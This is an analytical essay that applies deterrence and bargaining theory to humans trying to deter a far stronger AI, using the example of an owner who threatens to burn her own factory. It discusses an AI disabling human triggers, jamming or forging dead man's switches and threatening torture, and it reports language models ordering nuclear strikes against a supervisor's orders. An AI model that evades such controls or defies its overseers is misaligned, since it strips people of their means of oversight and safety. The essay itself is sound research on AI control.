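Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because the truth about a bluff would probably leak out. Retaliation would punish the leaders who attacked and keep them from dominating the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to wipe out the human race, so retaliating would be wrong.

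One paradox of deterrence is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. An intention usually matters because of the act it leads to, but the intention to retaliate also has a large effect on the enemy, and if it deters them, nobody gets hurt. Another paradox is that a rational and good person can't form this intention. She knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate when the time came, and she can't get around this by promising herself that she will. She might therefore be right to corrupt herself, for instance through a re-education program that would leave her vengeful enough to mean the threat.

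How much of this applies to burning the prize depends on who else needs it. If losing the turbine-blade factory would hurt only the invader, the moral problem mostly disappears, though it may still be irrational for the owner to burn it. The problem remains when someone wrecks power stations and farmland to spite an AI, because any people who survived its takeover would need them.

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to solve this problem in 1984 by arguing that if it is rational to adopt an intention, it is also rational to act on it, so long as nothing has happened that one didn't allow for when adopting it. The main objection discussed in *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) comes from the philosopher Mark Vorobej. He argues that the best disposition before an attack is a retaliatory one, but after an attack that disposition has failed to deter anyone, and the best disposition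 is a peaceful one. Even someone who always acts on the best disposition would therefore drop the plan to retaliate, and since she can foresee this, she can't sincerely intend to retaliate in the first place.

Gauthier later changed his mind. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) compares promises with threats, using the example of two farmers. One farmer gets help with his harvest by sincerely assuring the other that he will help in return. When his turn comes, he would be better off breaking his word, but keeping it still leaves him better off than if he had never given it, because his own crops are in. Gauthier thinks this makes it rational for him to help. The same reasoning does not support carrying out a failed threat. Suppose the farmer threatens to stop maintaining a lane that both farms use unless his neighbor shares the work, and the neighbor refuses. If he carries out the threat,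 he has no usable lane and is worse off than if he had never made the threat.

A threatener might still have reason to carry out a threat as part of a general policy. A company that always retaliates against price-cutters may lose money on one price war but gain overall. But the gains from a policy could not make up for carrying out what Gauthier calls an "apocalyptic threat", which would bring disaster on the threatener. He concludes that a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat.

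By this test the factory owner's threat is irrational in the original game, because she gets 0 if she burns the factory and would have got 5 without any threat. But when surrender is worth nothing, she gets 0 however she responds to the invasion, so burning the factory leaves her no worse off than if she had never made the threat. Gauthier's objection to apocalyptic threats relies on the threatener having something left to lose, so it has little force against people who are sure they will die anyway.

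MacIntosh thinks Gauthier's 1984 argument fails but that retaliation can still be rational, because people can have reason to change what they want. If wanting revenge would keep the owner safe, she has reason to start wanting it, and once she does, burning the factory gives her what she wants. This is close to Kavka's self-corruption, except that MacIntosh doesn't disapprove of it. David Lewis had already answered a similar argument in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He argued that if you implant a desire in yourself that clashes with everything else you care about, acting on it satisfies only that desire.

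Lewis agreed with Kavka that we should judge an intention separately from the act it leads to, but he didn't think that real nuclear deterrence involved the paradox. He argued that a president whose country had just been attacked wouldn't know how much of it was left, or whether a counterattack might save the rest, so striking back might be the best gamble available. The enemy also couldn't rule out that he would do something worse in anger than he had planned. Lewis thought that a country with a large nuclear arsenal could easily frighten its enemies.

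This helps superpowers more than it helps a woman with one factory, who would know that blowing it up couldn't save it. She also needs her neighbor to think she is at least 75 percent likely to do it, not just that she might.

### A target that can read intentions

People can usually bluff, which is simpler than corrupting themselves, so Kavka thought that situations like his nation's would be rare. They might be less rare with an AI as the opponent, because it could perhaps read officials' messages or predict from their past behavior what they would do under pressure. A group that has to argue about its decisions would find it especially hard to hide a bluff.

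If the AI could do this reliably, $q$ would equal the true probability that people would carry out the threat, whatever impression they gave. In the original game this probability is close to zero, so the uncertainty Lewis relied on would no longer protect anyone. But people who really would burn the factory wouldn't need to prove it with displays of fury, because the AI would already know.

Kavka's later toxin puzzle fits this situation well. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You get the money for the intention alone, whether or not you drink. It's hard to see how anyone could form that intention while knowing they will have no reason to go through with it. Gauthier says a rational person would decide to drink, and then drink, because she ends up far better off than if she had never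 formed the intention. He also imagines a cruder method, in which you have yourself tied to a couch overnight with a tube in your mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin in the morning.

An AI that can read intentions is like the billionaire, except that its reward is not attacking. Gauthier's preferred method won't work here, since someone who carries out a failed threat doesn't end up better off, so the remaining option is the couch. Brams and Kilgour make the related point that Gauthier's 1984 argument is sensible only if a precommitment guarantees retaliation. The weaker party therefore has reason to rely on machinery instead of resolve against a target that can't be bluffed. But the AI would probably be better at finding faults in the machinery than its builders.

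### Disarming strikes

Even a completely determined owner can't burn anything if commandos have already cut the wires. Let $m$ be the probability that the attacker disables the trigger in time, and $c$ the probability that the weaker side would use a trigger that survived. Then

$$q = (1-m)\,c$$

If the owner can destroy only the factory, her threat works only if $q$ is at least 0.75. So even if she would certainly set off the charges when able, the threat fails if the neighbor has more than a 25 percent chance of disarming them first. If she can inflict a loss of 1,000 and nothing else changes, the threat still works when the neighbor's chance of disarming them is as high as 92.5 percent.

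This argument may not justify acquiring as much destructive power as possible, because doing so usually changes other things too. Schelling warned that if one side becomes too capable of a surprise attack, its enemy may strike first for fear of losing its own weapons. In the inequality, this fear raises $S$, the security the stronger side would gain by removing the weaker one.

Suppose the factory is worth only 10 to the neighbor, while an invasion still costs 5 and buying blades is still worth 20. The neighbor has no reason to invade, with or without a threat. Then the owner hires saboteurs who could do 1,000 worth of damage. The neighbor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they will do it even if left alone, so getting rid of them is worth 100. It also thinks it could catch them in time with a probability of 95 percent, which makes $q$ at most 0.05. Invading now gives it at least

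$$10 + 100 - 5 - 0.05 \times 1{,}000 = 55$$

compared with 20 from peace. The neighbor invades, even though it never much wanted the factory. The saboteurs would have protected her if they had been harder to catch or less frightening in peacetime.

Explosives under her own machines have the advantage of doing little to raise $S$, because they can't hurt anyone who stays on the other side of the border. The neighbor might still try to disable them, but only to get the factory.

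She could make the threat harder to disable by installing several triggers. Suppose the neighbor has a 90 percent chance of finding any given trigger, and any one of them is enough to destroy the factory. If the chances are independent, she needs 14 triggers for at least a 75 percent chance that one survives. But every extra trigger can also go off by mistake. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of this per year, 14 triggers give her about an even chance of an accident within fifty years. Assuming independence is also optimistic when the attacker is an AI. If the triggers use the same software, or the same people know where they all are, a method that works against one will probably work against the rest.

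### Threats that expire

A trigger that is safe from being disarmed today may not be safe in five years if the stronger side is getting stronger. Goldstein thinks such power shifts are one of the main reasons people and AIs might fail to keep a peace both prefer to war. He expects AI capabilities to grow with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps faster once AIs improve one another. An AI might honestly accept a bargain now and have good reason to break it later. It can't easily make a credible promise not to, because nobody could punish it for breaking the promise.

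Suppose an AI with the same payoffs replaces the neighbor. At first the owner's trigger works 90 percent of the time, so the AI would get 95 − 90 = 5 from attacking and settles for 20 instead. Later it learns to disable the trigger half the time, and attacking becomes worth 45. The owner can foresee this from the start.

Goldstein worries that a declining party in this position will fight while it still can, and that the rising party, expecting this, may strike first. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a strike made before the balance could change. A far weaker party can't win a preventive war, but it could threaten to destroy everything now unless the AI stops improving itself. Forcing the AI to stop is harder than deterring it. Schelling writes that burning the bridges behind you may be enough to stop an enemy's advance, but to make him retreat you have to set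 fire to the grass behind you while the wind is blowing toward him. Goldstein also doubts that the two sides could compromise on self-improvement, because allowing even a little would shift power further.

If the AI's power grows gradually, the owner may be able to avoid war by making concessions, according to later work by Fearon that Goldstein cites. When attacking becomes worth 45 to the AI, she can raise its share of the peacetime total from 20 to 45 and keep 55 for herself. When the trigger works only a tenth of the time, the AI will want 85, and she can keep 15. She avoids war but ends up with almost as little as if the AI had attacked. Sudden jumps in power are more dangerous, since the AI might go from respecting the trigger to being able to disable it before she can make a new offer.

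A dead man's switch, which goes off unless someone keeps sending a signal, seems to solve this problem. An example is the pedal that stops a train if the driver collapses. If breaking the bargain would set off the switch, people don't have to trust the AI's promises. They also don't need the nerve to retaliate, because the retaliation happens if they do nothing.

The AI could still grow, though, and find better ways to jam the switch or forge the signal, which would reduce $q$. Even a switch that was certain to work might not be enough if it destroyed only the prize. Once the AI can make its own turbine blades and invade with almost no losses, even a small worry about what people might do next would make it attack. An AI that was already strong might not let anyone finish building the switch. Goldstein makes this point about off-switches, since agreeing to install one means agreeing to shift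 power.

The switch works well against extermination, because if the AI kills everyone, the signal stops and the switch is triggered. But if the AI takes over and leaves people alive, they still have to decide whether to keep sending the signal. This is the original game again, with a pension of 5 for those who send it and nothing for those who don't. An AI that wanted nearly everything could leave a few people alive and comfortable enough to keep sending it. People could connect the switch to something else, such as sensors that detect foreign troops, but they would again have to choose between false alarms and salami tactics.

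## Whether a stronger agent would yield to threats

The deterrence inequality assumes an attacker that considers each threat separately and takes whichever option leaves it better off. Such an agent is easy to deter, and for the same reason it will attract many threats. If the neighbor is known to back off whenever someone has wired a factory with explosives, every factory owner along the border has a reason to buy explosives. The neighbor might do better by never backing off, provided the owners know this in advance and therefore don't buy explosives.

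### A policy of never paying

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue for such a policy with a story about blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim \$1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless he wires her \$1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that he will pay, and her predictions are perfect. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether the victim should pay once he receives her demand.

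Under causal and evidential decision theory, the two standard theories of rational choice, a blackmail victim should pay, because losing \$1,000 is better than losing \$1,000,000. But blackmailers look for victims who reason this way. Under functional decision theory, he should choose whichever output of his decision procedure would turn out best, counting its effect on anyone who predicts that procedure. If he would pay, he gets blackmailed and loses \$1,000, whereas if he would refuse, the blackmailer foresees this and never writes. He should therefore refuse even if he has already received the letter.

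An AI could refuse without accepting this theory. Yudkowsky and Soares note that agents following the standard theories would pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse before any letter came. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AI could bind itself by publicly rewriting its goals so that it regarded giving in to blackmail as very bad in itself. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein argue that anyone designing an agent should want it to follow the best overall policy, which is to refuse even after the threat is under way.

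The policy has exceptions, though. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability $e$. Refusing then costs \$1,000,000 × $e$ on average, so it beats paying only if $e$ is below 0.1 percent. At 0.09 percent the average loss is \$900 and the victim should refuse. At 0.11 percent it is \$1,100 and he should pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011 percent for the second case, apparently a slip.)

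The same calculation works for the factory. Let $e$ be the probability that the owner would burn it when invaded by a neighbor she knew would ignore her threats. A neighbor that never yields gets $95 - 100e$ on average, against 20 from peace, so it does better by never yielding only if $e$ is below 0.75. This is the same threshold as before, but the only threats that count toward $e$ are those the owner would make and carry out even if she knew they wouldn't work.

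The owner's reason for buying the explosives therefore matters. If she only wanted to influence the neighbor, she has no reason to wire the factory once the neighbor can't be influenced. But an owner who expects to be killed anyway may burn it whatever the neighbor's policy is. The neighbor then has to treat her like a flood risk, because a policy of never giving in won't stop her from destroying the factory.

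The argument has another weak point when the target is an AI. The blackmailer in the story is a perfect predictor, but here the threats come from people, who would have to predict an agent much smarter than they are. If they can't tell whether it would yield, its policy won't affect what they do, and it will have to deal with whatever triggers they have built. It could try to make its policy obvious, perhaps by ignoring a few threats and accepting heavy losses, but that may not be enough. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, mention that the United States has a reputation for strictly refusing to negotiate with groups that take its citizens hostage, and groups have gone on taking them.

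### Extortion or self-defense?

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* points out that an agent that ignored every statement of the form "unless you do this, I'll do that" couldn't buy a latte, because the barista withholds it until the customer pays. An agent that refuses to give in to threats therefore needs a rule for telling them from ordinary bargaining, and whether "we will burn it if you take it" counts as a threat depends on the rule.

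One rule compares each outcome with what the target would have had if the two sides had never dealt with each other. The neighbor would have 0 without the owner's blades. If it invades and she burns the factory, it has −5, because it spent 5 on invading. Her threat takes nothing from the neighbor that it would have had on its own, so it looks like self-defense. A threat to use saboteurs in the neighbor's power stations does not, since they would destroy things that have nothing to do with her.

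Under another rule, a harmful act counts as a threat if the agent wouldn't want to do it when it had no influence on anybody. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes threats in roughly this way. By this rule the owner is an extortionist, at least when surrender is worth 5 to her, because her only interest in burning her own factory is to influence the neighbor. The invasion isn't a threat, because the neighbor wants the factory itself, so an expansionist agent would presumably favor this rule.

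The first rule favors the owner, but both sides have to agree on the baseline. World Politics Review's *The Changing Nature of Coercive Power* quotes Schelling's remark that the difference between a threat and a promise "sometimes depends on where the baseline is located". *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) gives a real example, a scholarly dispute over American threats against China in the 1950s. Americans saw the threats as protecting Taiwan, while Beijing saw them as forcing China to accept the division of its own country.

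With an AI, the disagreement over the baseline could be much worse. If people had never existed, nobody would have built the AI, so measured against that baseline everything it has is a gain. But it could just as well use today's Earth with the people removed as its baseline. The whole planet would then be available to it, and it would count every field that people keep as a loss they impose on it by threatening to destroy things.

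Bargaining theorists have tried to find rules for dividing gains that don't reward threats. It's harder than it sounds, as the forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* illustrates. It starts from the cooperative-competitive or "CoCo" value, which for two players who can pay each other works like this. Take the largest total $T$ they could produce together. Then imagine a contest in which each tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's, and let $D$ be the first player's lead when both play well. The first player's share is

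$$\frac{T + D}{2}$$

and the other player gets the rest. In the factory example $T$ is 100, and the shares depend on what the owner can destroy.

| What the owner can do | $D$ | Neighbor's share | Owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 95 | 5 |
| Burn the factory | −5 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| Burn it, and do 900 of damage elsewhere at any time | −905 | −402.5 | 502.5 |

In the last row, the neighbor pays an enormous tribute to a woman whose factory is worth 100. An agent that bargained like this would be an attractive target for blackmail.

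The *ROSE value*, from the same series of posts, is meant to fix this. Adding a button that lets one player destroy the other's payoff doesn't change the ROSE payoffs, however powerful the button is. The owner would therefore get nothing for having saboteurs. It is less clear whether she would get anything for being able to burn the factory, since that is partly a destructive button and partly just the freedom not to sell. One critic gives the example of a baker who can either sell a loaf or throw it away, and calculates that ROSE would have the customer pay him one cent, which doesn't cover his ingredients. The baker can protect himself by agreeing on a price before he bakes, but the owner can't do the same because her factory is already built when the neighbor arrives.

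ROSE also has a known difficulty with conditional threats, such as "if you invade, I'll burn it." This work gives people some reason to hope that a sophisticated AI would distinguish a burning factory from a bombed power station, but it doesn't establish a rule that the AI would be irrational to reject. People can rely most on a threat that they would carry out anyway and that deprives the AI of nothing it would have had without them.

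### Commitment races

If the neighbor gains by being unable to yield and the owner gains by being unable to surrender, each has a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, warns that agents who choose actions by their consequences can end up racing to make commitments as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. The payoffs in the factory example are as follows, with the neighbor's first.

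| | Owner wires the factory to burn | Owner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor binds itself to invade | −5, 0 | 95, 5 |
| Neighbor stays flexible | 20, 80 | 95, 5 |

If the neighbor commits to invading first and the owner sees this, she does best not to wire the factory. If she wires it first and the neighbor sees this, the neighbor does best not to invade. But if each acts before hearing about the other, the neighbor invades and the factory burns, although both would have preferred either of the other outcomes. A party that hurries to commit first also knows very little about its opponent, so it can easily bind itself to something the other side would never accept.

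An AI that thinks much faster than people could bind itself to ignore threats while a government was still arranging a meeting. But a commitment only works on an opponent who learns of it, believes it and hasn't already made one. People might have no way to check whether the AI had really bound itself, so they might reasonably keep wiring factories with explosives. The AI would then face real explosives, a threat it understands perfectly well. Being slow and hard to inform is therefore an advantage here, though a dangerous one. People can also start early, by installing triggers before any such AI exists.

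Committing first gives less of an advantage against an agent that follows functional decision theory. Such an agent follows the policy that would have been best all along, so it acts as though it had committed before anyone set up the trigger. It would ignore a trigger that people installed because they expected it to yield, but it would yield to one they would have installed regardless. Speed probably helps an AI most in finding ways to disarm the trigger, because disarming it doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the AI's commitments.

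Perhaps very capable agents would find a way out of these races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that each side settle on its commitment before simulating the other, so that foreseeing the other's commitment couldn't pressure either side into conceding. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw and scaled back the claim. The remaining method is meant to prevent disaster when the two commitments clash only slightly, as when one side insists on 60 percent and the other on 45. Another proposal is a compulsory delay before commitments become binding, so that each side can inspect the other's commitment and withdraw its own. Each side would then have to be sure that the other hadn't already secretly bound itself.

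### Is a weak party easier to give in to?

Militarily stronger states have a surprisingly poor record when they make threats. Sechser collected 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which a state demanded a material change from another under threat of force. The target complied fully in 41 percent of cases. States that spent more on their military than their target succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the rest. Nuclear powers threatening countries without nuclear weapons succeeded in only 6 of 33 cases.

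*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) offers an explanation of why a weak state might refuse to yield to a strong one, using a formal model and the example of the Soviet Union's demands on Finland in 1939. A country that gives in gets a reputation for giving in, which hurts it if the challenger is strong enough to come back for more. The challenger could compensate the target by demanding less or offering something in return, but a militarily stronger challenger is more likely to underestimate how much compensation the target needs. Stalin wanted a naval base and a strip of territory near Leningrad, and he didn't think the Finns would dare refuse, but they did. According to Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, the war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland lost more land than Stalin had first demanded.

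Cebul and colleagues think there is a simpler reason for such refusals, which is that the target may expect further demands whatever it does and so see nothing to gain by giving in. They asked 1,028 Americans to imagine that China had demanded recognition of its claim to some disputed islands. Respondents who read that China was militarily stronger found its threats more believable and its assurances less so. Respondents found the assurances more believable if they read that China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam.

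All of this suggests that being far weaker gives the factory owner one advantage, because the neighbor can obey her threat and stay out without worrying that she'll make larger demands later. The closest test is in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018), which again uses more than 200 threats and finds that states are more willing to give in when they don't expect to be challenged again.

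The numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. A challenger that spends less than its target can have a capable army, and a minor power threatened a major one in only 16 of the 242 pairs of states in the data. Weak states may also make threats mainly when they want something small. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser lists other explanations for the failures of strong states, including that they may ask for too much. His data also leave out threats meant to preserve the status quo, the kind the owner makes. Several studies of those threats have found that military strength helps.

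A party too weak to win a battle may still be able to make further demands, depending on what she threatens. Suppose the owner uses her explosives to demand higher prices for her blades. The neighbor gains 20 from trade, so if she asks for more than that, it can stop buying and let her burn the factory. If she instead had saboteurs who could do 900 of damage, she could demand hundreds, and do so again the next year. The neighbor therefore has a much better reason to refuse on principle when she threatens sabotage. A threat to burn only the prize was weak in the earlier calculations because it could do so little damage, but that limit also makes it safer to give in to.

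An AI might still refuse to give in if it expects to deal with many other groups of people, or with other AIs, because giving in once could encourage the others to threaten it too. This would matter less to an AI that faced a united humanity and expected to meet nobody else.

### Counter-threats

The stronger side can make threats too. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* notes that an AI might publicly change its goals not only to resist blackmail but also to blackmail others more effectively, since a blackmailer's usual problem is that nobody believes it will follow through.

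A counter-threat could undo the advantage of having nothing to lose. Suppose the neighbor plans to kill the owner, so that surrendering and burning the factory are both worth 0 to her. It could offer her a pension for surrendering, but it could also threaten to respond to burning with something worse than death, an outcome she would rate at −100. If she thinks there is even a 5 percent chance that it means this, burning is worth −5 to her and surrendering is still worth 0. Unlike the pension, the threat costs the neighbor nothing if it succeeds.

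Once the factory had burned down, the neighbor would have little reason to carry out the threat, and her own threat is hard to believe for the same reason. But a vastly superior AI could carry out such a threat without losing much, and might want other people to see it do so.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument works for the weak as well. If the AI can predict that people will burn the factory no matter what it threatens to do to them, it gains nothing by threatening them. The argument fits this case better than the original one, because here the threatener is the good predictor. But very few people could stick to such a policy when the alternative was torture, and the AI would know which ones could. Once armed, a trigger that nobody can switch off would make it pointless to threaten anyone, though the AI could still threaten the engineers beforehand. And if the AI has irrevocably bound itself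 to retaliate, the automatic trigger would destroy the factory and the AI would still carry out its threat, which could leave people worse off than if it had just killed them.

### Making failed threats less destructive

Oesterheld and colleagues work on a way to reduce the damage when threats fail. Suppose Alice threatens to spend \$100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob has an AI agent that bargains for him, and he gives it a *surrogate goal*: to treat Alice burning \$100 as just as bad as her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to persuade Bob's agent. But if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues have tried to make language models behave this way, and training or a multi-step procedure worked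 better than a simple instruction.

Surrogate goals are a special case of *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to the way parties bargain that leave none of them worse off. Bob doesn't need to know whether Alice would have made a threat or whether his agent would have given in, because the chances of each stay the same and only the damage changes. A vow never to give in doesn't offer Alice this guarantee, because she loses her bargaining power. Even with a surrogate goal, the guarantee is imperfect for Bob, because Alice has no particular reason to prefer the harmless threat. He could make his agent a little less willing to give in to the harmful one, but Alice may still make that threat if she hasn't understood the arrangement.

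In the factory example, the neighbor would adopt the surrogate goal. Burning the factory would cost the owner her pension of 5, so the neighbor might start to care as much about her burning 5 of her own savings as about losing the factory. If it then invaded, she would burn her savings instead of the factory and still end up with 0, while the neighbor would have a working factory and 95 instead of −5.

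She would be foolish to agree to this on the neighbor's word. If it only pretends to care about her savings, it can invade, let her burn the savings, and keep the factory. She would have to verify that the new goal is real, that it matters to the neighbor as much as the old one, and that the neighbor won't remove it after she has taken out the explosives. The neighbor would have to verify that she has taken out all of the explosives, because otherwise she could threaten both the factory and her savings.

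An AI could probably check a basement more easily than people could check an AI's goals. That is awkward because people would be giving up a threat that doesn't depend on what the AI cares about in exchange for one that does. A surrogate goal on the human side might be more practical, especially against threats of torture. People can't decide to dread something harmless as much as torture, but they might build an AI negotiator that did, and let the other AI inspect it. They would also have to convince the other AI that the negotiator had the power to decide and that nobody would overrule it when the threats began.

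## Experiments with people and AI models

Economists have tested whether people will destroy their own money to keep someone else from taking it. In the power-to-take game, two players each have some income, and the first decides what share of the second player's income to take. Before the transfer, the second player can destroy any amount of her own income, but none of his, and the first player then gets his share of whatever is left.

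In *The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power to Take Game*, Bosman and van Winden (1999) ran the game with 78 students in Amsterdam. The students first spent half an hour on a computer task that paid up to 15 guilders (about \$7.50 at the time). The takers claimed 58.5 percent of their partners' income on average. Eight of the 39 partners destroyed income, although a purely self-interested partner would destroy nothing as long as she got to keep something. Six destroyed all their income, one destroyed 99 percent and one destroyed 30 percent.

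Nobody destroyed any income when the taker claimed less than 70 percent, so takers who claimed 60 to 69 percent got everything they claimed. Four of the 13 people who stood to lose 70 to 79 percent destroyed income, as did four of the six who stood to lose 80 percent or more. As a result, takers who claimed 70 to 79 percent ended up with less than 60 percent on average, and those who claimed 80 percent or more ended up with less than half. These figures are rough because there were only 39 pairs, but the most profitable share to claim seems to have been about two-thirds.

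The victim loses less by destroying everything when the taker claims a larger share. A student with 15 guilders who faces a take rate of 70 percent gives up 4.50 guilders by destroying everything and deprives the taker of 10.50. At 90 percent, she gives up only 1.50 and deprives the taker of 13.50. For the same reason, the factory owner's threat was more believable when surrender was worth nothing to her.

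Nearly all the takers took something, as expected from the deterrence inequality when an attacker gains nothing from restraint, spends nothing on the attack and risks only the prize. The prospect of destruction could still affect how much they took. Some takers said they avoided extreme rates because they expected their partners to respond by destroying everything.

### Anger and larger stakes

The students also rated their emotions on a seven-point scale. Those who destroyed income averaged 5.9 for irritation and 5.3 for contempt, compared with 3.6 and 2.4 for the others. Ratings of "anger" didn't predict destruction, but Bosman and van Winden regard irritation as a mild form of anger. People who destroyed their income tended to say they didn't want the taker to have any of it. Some who destroyed nothing said they had been very tempted but needed the money. The published article, Bosman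 and van Winden (2002), *Emotional Hazard in a Power-to-take Experiment*, also concludes that negative emotions drive destruction.

Anger may not explain all of the burning, since destroying income costs a responder little when most of it would be taken anyway. Galeotti later attributed around 70 percent of the punishment in earlier experiments to the method of punishment the game offers, according to *Giving and Costless Retaliation in the Power-to-Take Game* (Drouvelis, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023).

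To the extent that destruction depends on anger, a taker can try not to provoke it. Among the 22 Amsterdam students who said what take rate they had expected, only those who had expected a lower rate than they faced destroyed anything. An AI that understood people well might lead them to expect a very high take rate and then take slightly less.

*Emotion at Stake* (Bosman, Hennig-Schmidt and van Winden, 2016) tested whether people who would burn \$7.50 out of spite would also burn money they really need. The experiment involved 144 students in Chengdu, China. Half of the pairs played with 30 yuan each and the other half with 300 yuan each, which was more than an average month's net income in the surrounding countryside. Among those who could destroy their money, 47 percent did so at the low stakes and 39 percent at the high stakes. They destroyed 28 and 22 percent of it on average. Neither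 the average amount destroyed nor the average amount taken differed significantly between the two groups.

People playing for the larger sum were less likely than the low-stakes group to destroy their money when the taker claimed less than about 80 percent, and more likely when he claimed more. This is mildly encouraging for people facing an attacker that wants everything, though a month's income is much less than a home or a country.

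Takers don't always expect retaliation. In an experiment by Drouvelis and colleagues with 162 students in Osaka, takers in the standard game claimed 62 percent on average, and most of their partners destroyed nothing. In another version, partners could also destroy the taker's own money at no cost to themselves, which strategists would call punishment. Partners retaliated more often, but takers did not take significantly less. The take rate fell below 30 percent only when takers could also give money. Drouvelis and colleagues suggest that taking then looked so plainly wrong that takers expected harsh retaliation. So even a real willingness to retaliate may not deter a taker who fails to predict it, even when both sides are students.

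### Burning what is left after a defeat

In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013) paired people in a game where each player divided an endowment between production and fighting. A player who did two-thirds of the total spending on fighting had a two-thirds chance of winning. The winner could take any share of what the loser had produced. If neither player spent anything on fighting, both kept all they had produced.

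In the version called Total Conquest, the loser could do nothing about this. In Scorched Earth, the loser could destroy his product before the winner decided how much to take. In Resistance, he could destroy it after seeing the winner's decision. The 206 participants each played ten rounds against changing opponents and ten against the same one. The table gives average results as percentages of the endowment.

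| | Total Conquest | Scorched Earth | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent on fighting, changing opponents | 63 | 57 | 46 |
| Earnings, changing opponents | 37 | 34 | 47 |
| Spent on fighting, same opponent | 38 | 37 | 28 |
| Earnings, same opponent | 62 | 54 | 65 |

When opponents changed, everyone did best in Resistance. Winners took 98 percent of the loser's product in Total Conquest but 65 percent in Resistance, where losers destroyed everything about a fifth of the time. This made winning less profitable, so people spent less on fighting and more on production.

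Losers destroyed even more in Scorched Earth than in Resistance, an average of 35 percent of their product compared with 25 percent, but winners took 93 percent of what remained. Earnings were no better than in Total Conquest, and the drop in fighting was too small to be statistically clear. Losers had to destroy their product before winners chose how much to take, so they couldn't reward a winner for taking less.

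The factory owner's position may be closer to Scorched Earth, because the winner in Resistance announces a take rate and can't raise it later, while a conqueror who captures an intact factory usually can take more than promised. An AI that had promised to leave people a share could do the same.

People were also less willing to destroy what they only expected to lose. In Resistance, losers who saw take rates in the highest fifth, averaging 87.5 percent, destroyed 57 percent of their product. Losers in Scorched Earth faced slightly higher take rates but destroyed only 35 percent, because they had to decide before the winner did. Lacomba and colleagues suggest that anger at what someone has done moves people more than fear of what he might do. This is a problem for the owner, who may have to burn her factory before the invader has done anything to make her angry enough to do it.

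When people played the same opponent repeatedly, they fought less in all three versions, and the differences in fighting between the versions were no longer statistically significant. Between 31 and 42 percent of pairs settled into a lasting peace, and being able to destroy things made no clear difference to that share. Pairs who made peace after fighting did so only after one player had spent nothing on fighting for a round, which meant certain defeat if the other player spent anything. Destroying income did not help bring peace. Spending nothing did help, but a far weaker party can't easily copy that gesture, because giving up a fight it would have lost anyway proves very little.

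All these experiments favored the defender, because the means of destruction always worked and the taker had no chance to disable it. Even so, the 57 percent in Resistance is below the 75 percent that the factory owner needs when she can burn only her factory. The comparison is rough, since the players were about equally strong and nobody's life was at stake. People who expected to die might burn things much more readily. But a superior attacker would also try to disable the means of destruction, and any chance of success would lower the figure.

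### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have also had AI models threaten one another. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put several language models in charge of rival countries. All the models escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behavior, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

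In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) looked more closely at how models respond to threats. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both models announced an intended action and separately chose their actual one, without seeing the other's choice. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

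Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear actions, from putting forces on alert to launching strikes, after which he could observe the opponent's response. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of these actions, and after 18 percent of those at or above the level of using tactical nuclear weapons. The models' options included eight concessions, but no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of their choices.

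The rules of the game may partly explain this result, which looks bad for deterrence. On each turn, the side that had escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that backed down while its opponent kept escalating would therefore lose territory automatically. A country that yielded to a real nuclear threat might also lose some territory, but it could save its cities, and the scoring gave the models little incentive to protect cities. The models also made many of their threats to get an opponent to give something up, whereas the factory owner only wants her neighbor to stay at home.

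Payne also reports that mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of preventing it. When Claude played itself, both sides had a record of following through, and they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished by the seventh. But GPT-5.2 was rated just as credible when it played itself, and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in all 40 turns. The outcome presumably depends on what each side is credibly committed to doing. GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint in the open-ended games, and it lost all four that it played against other models.

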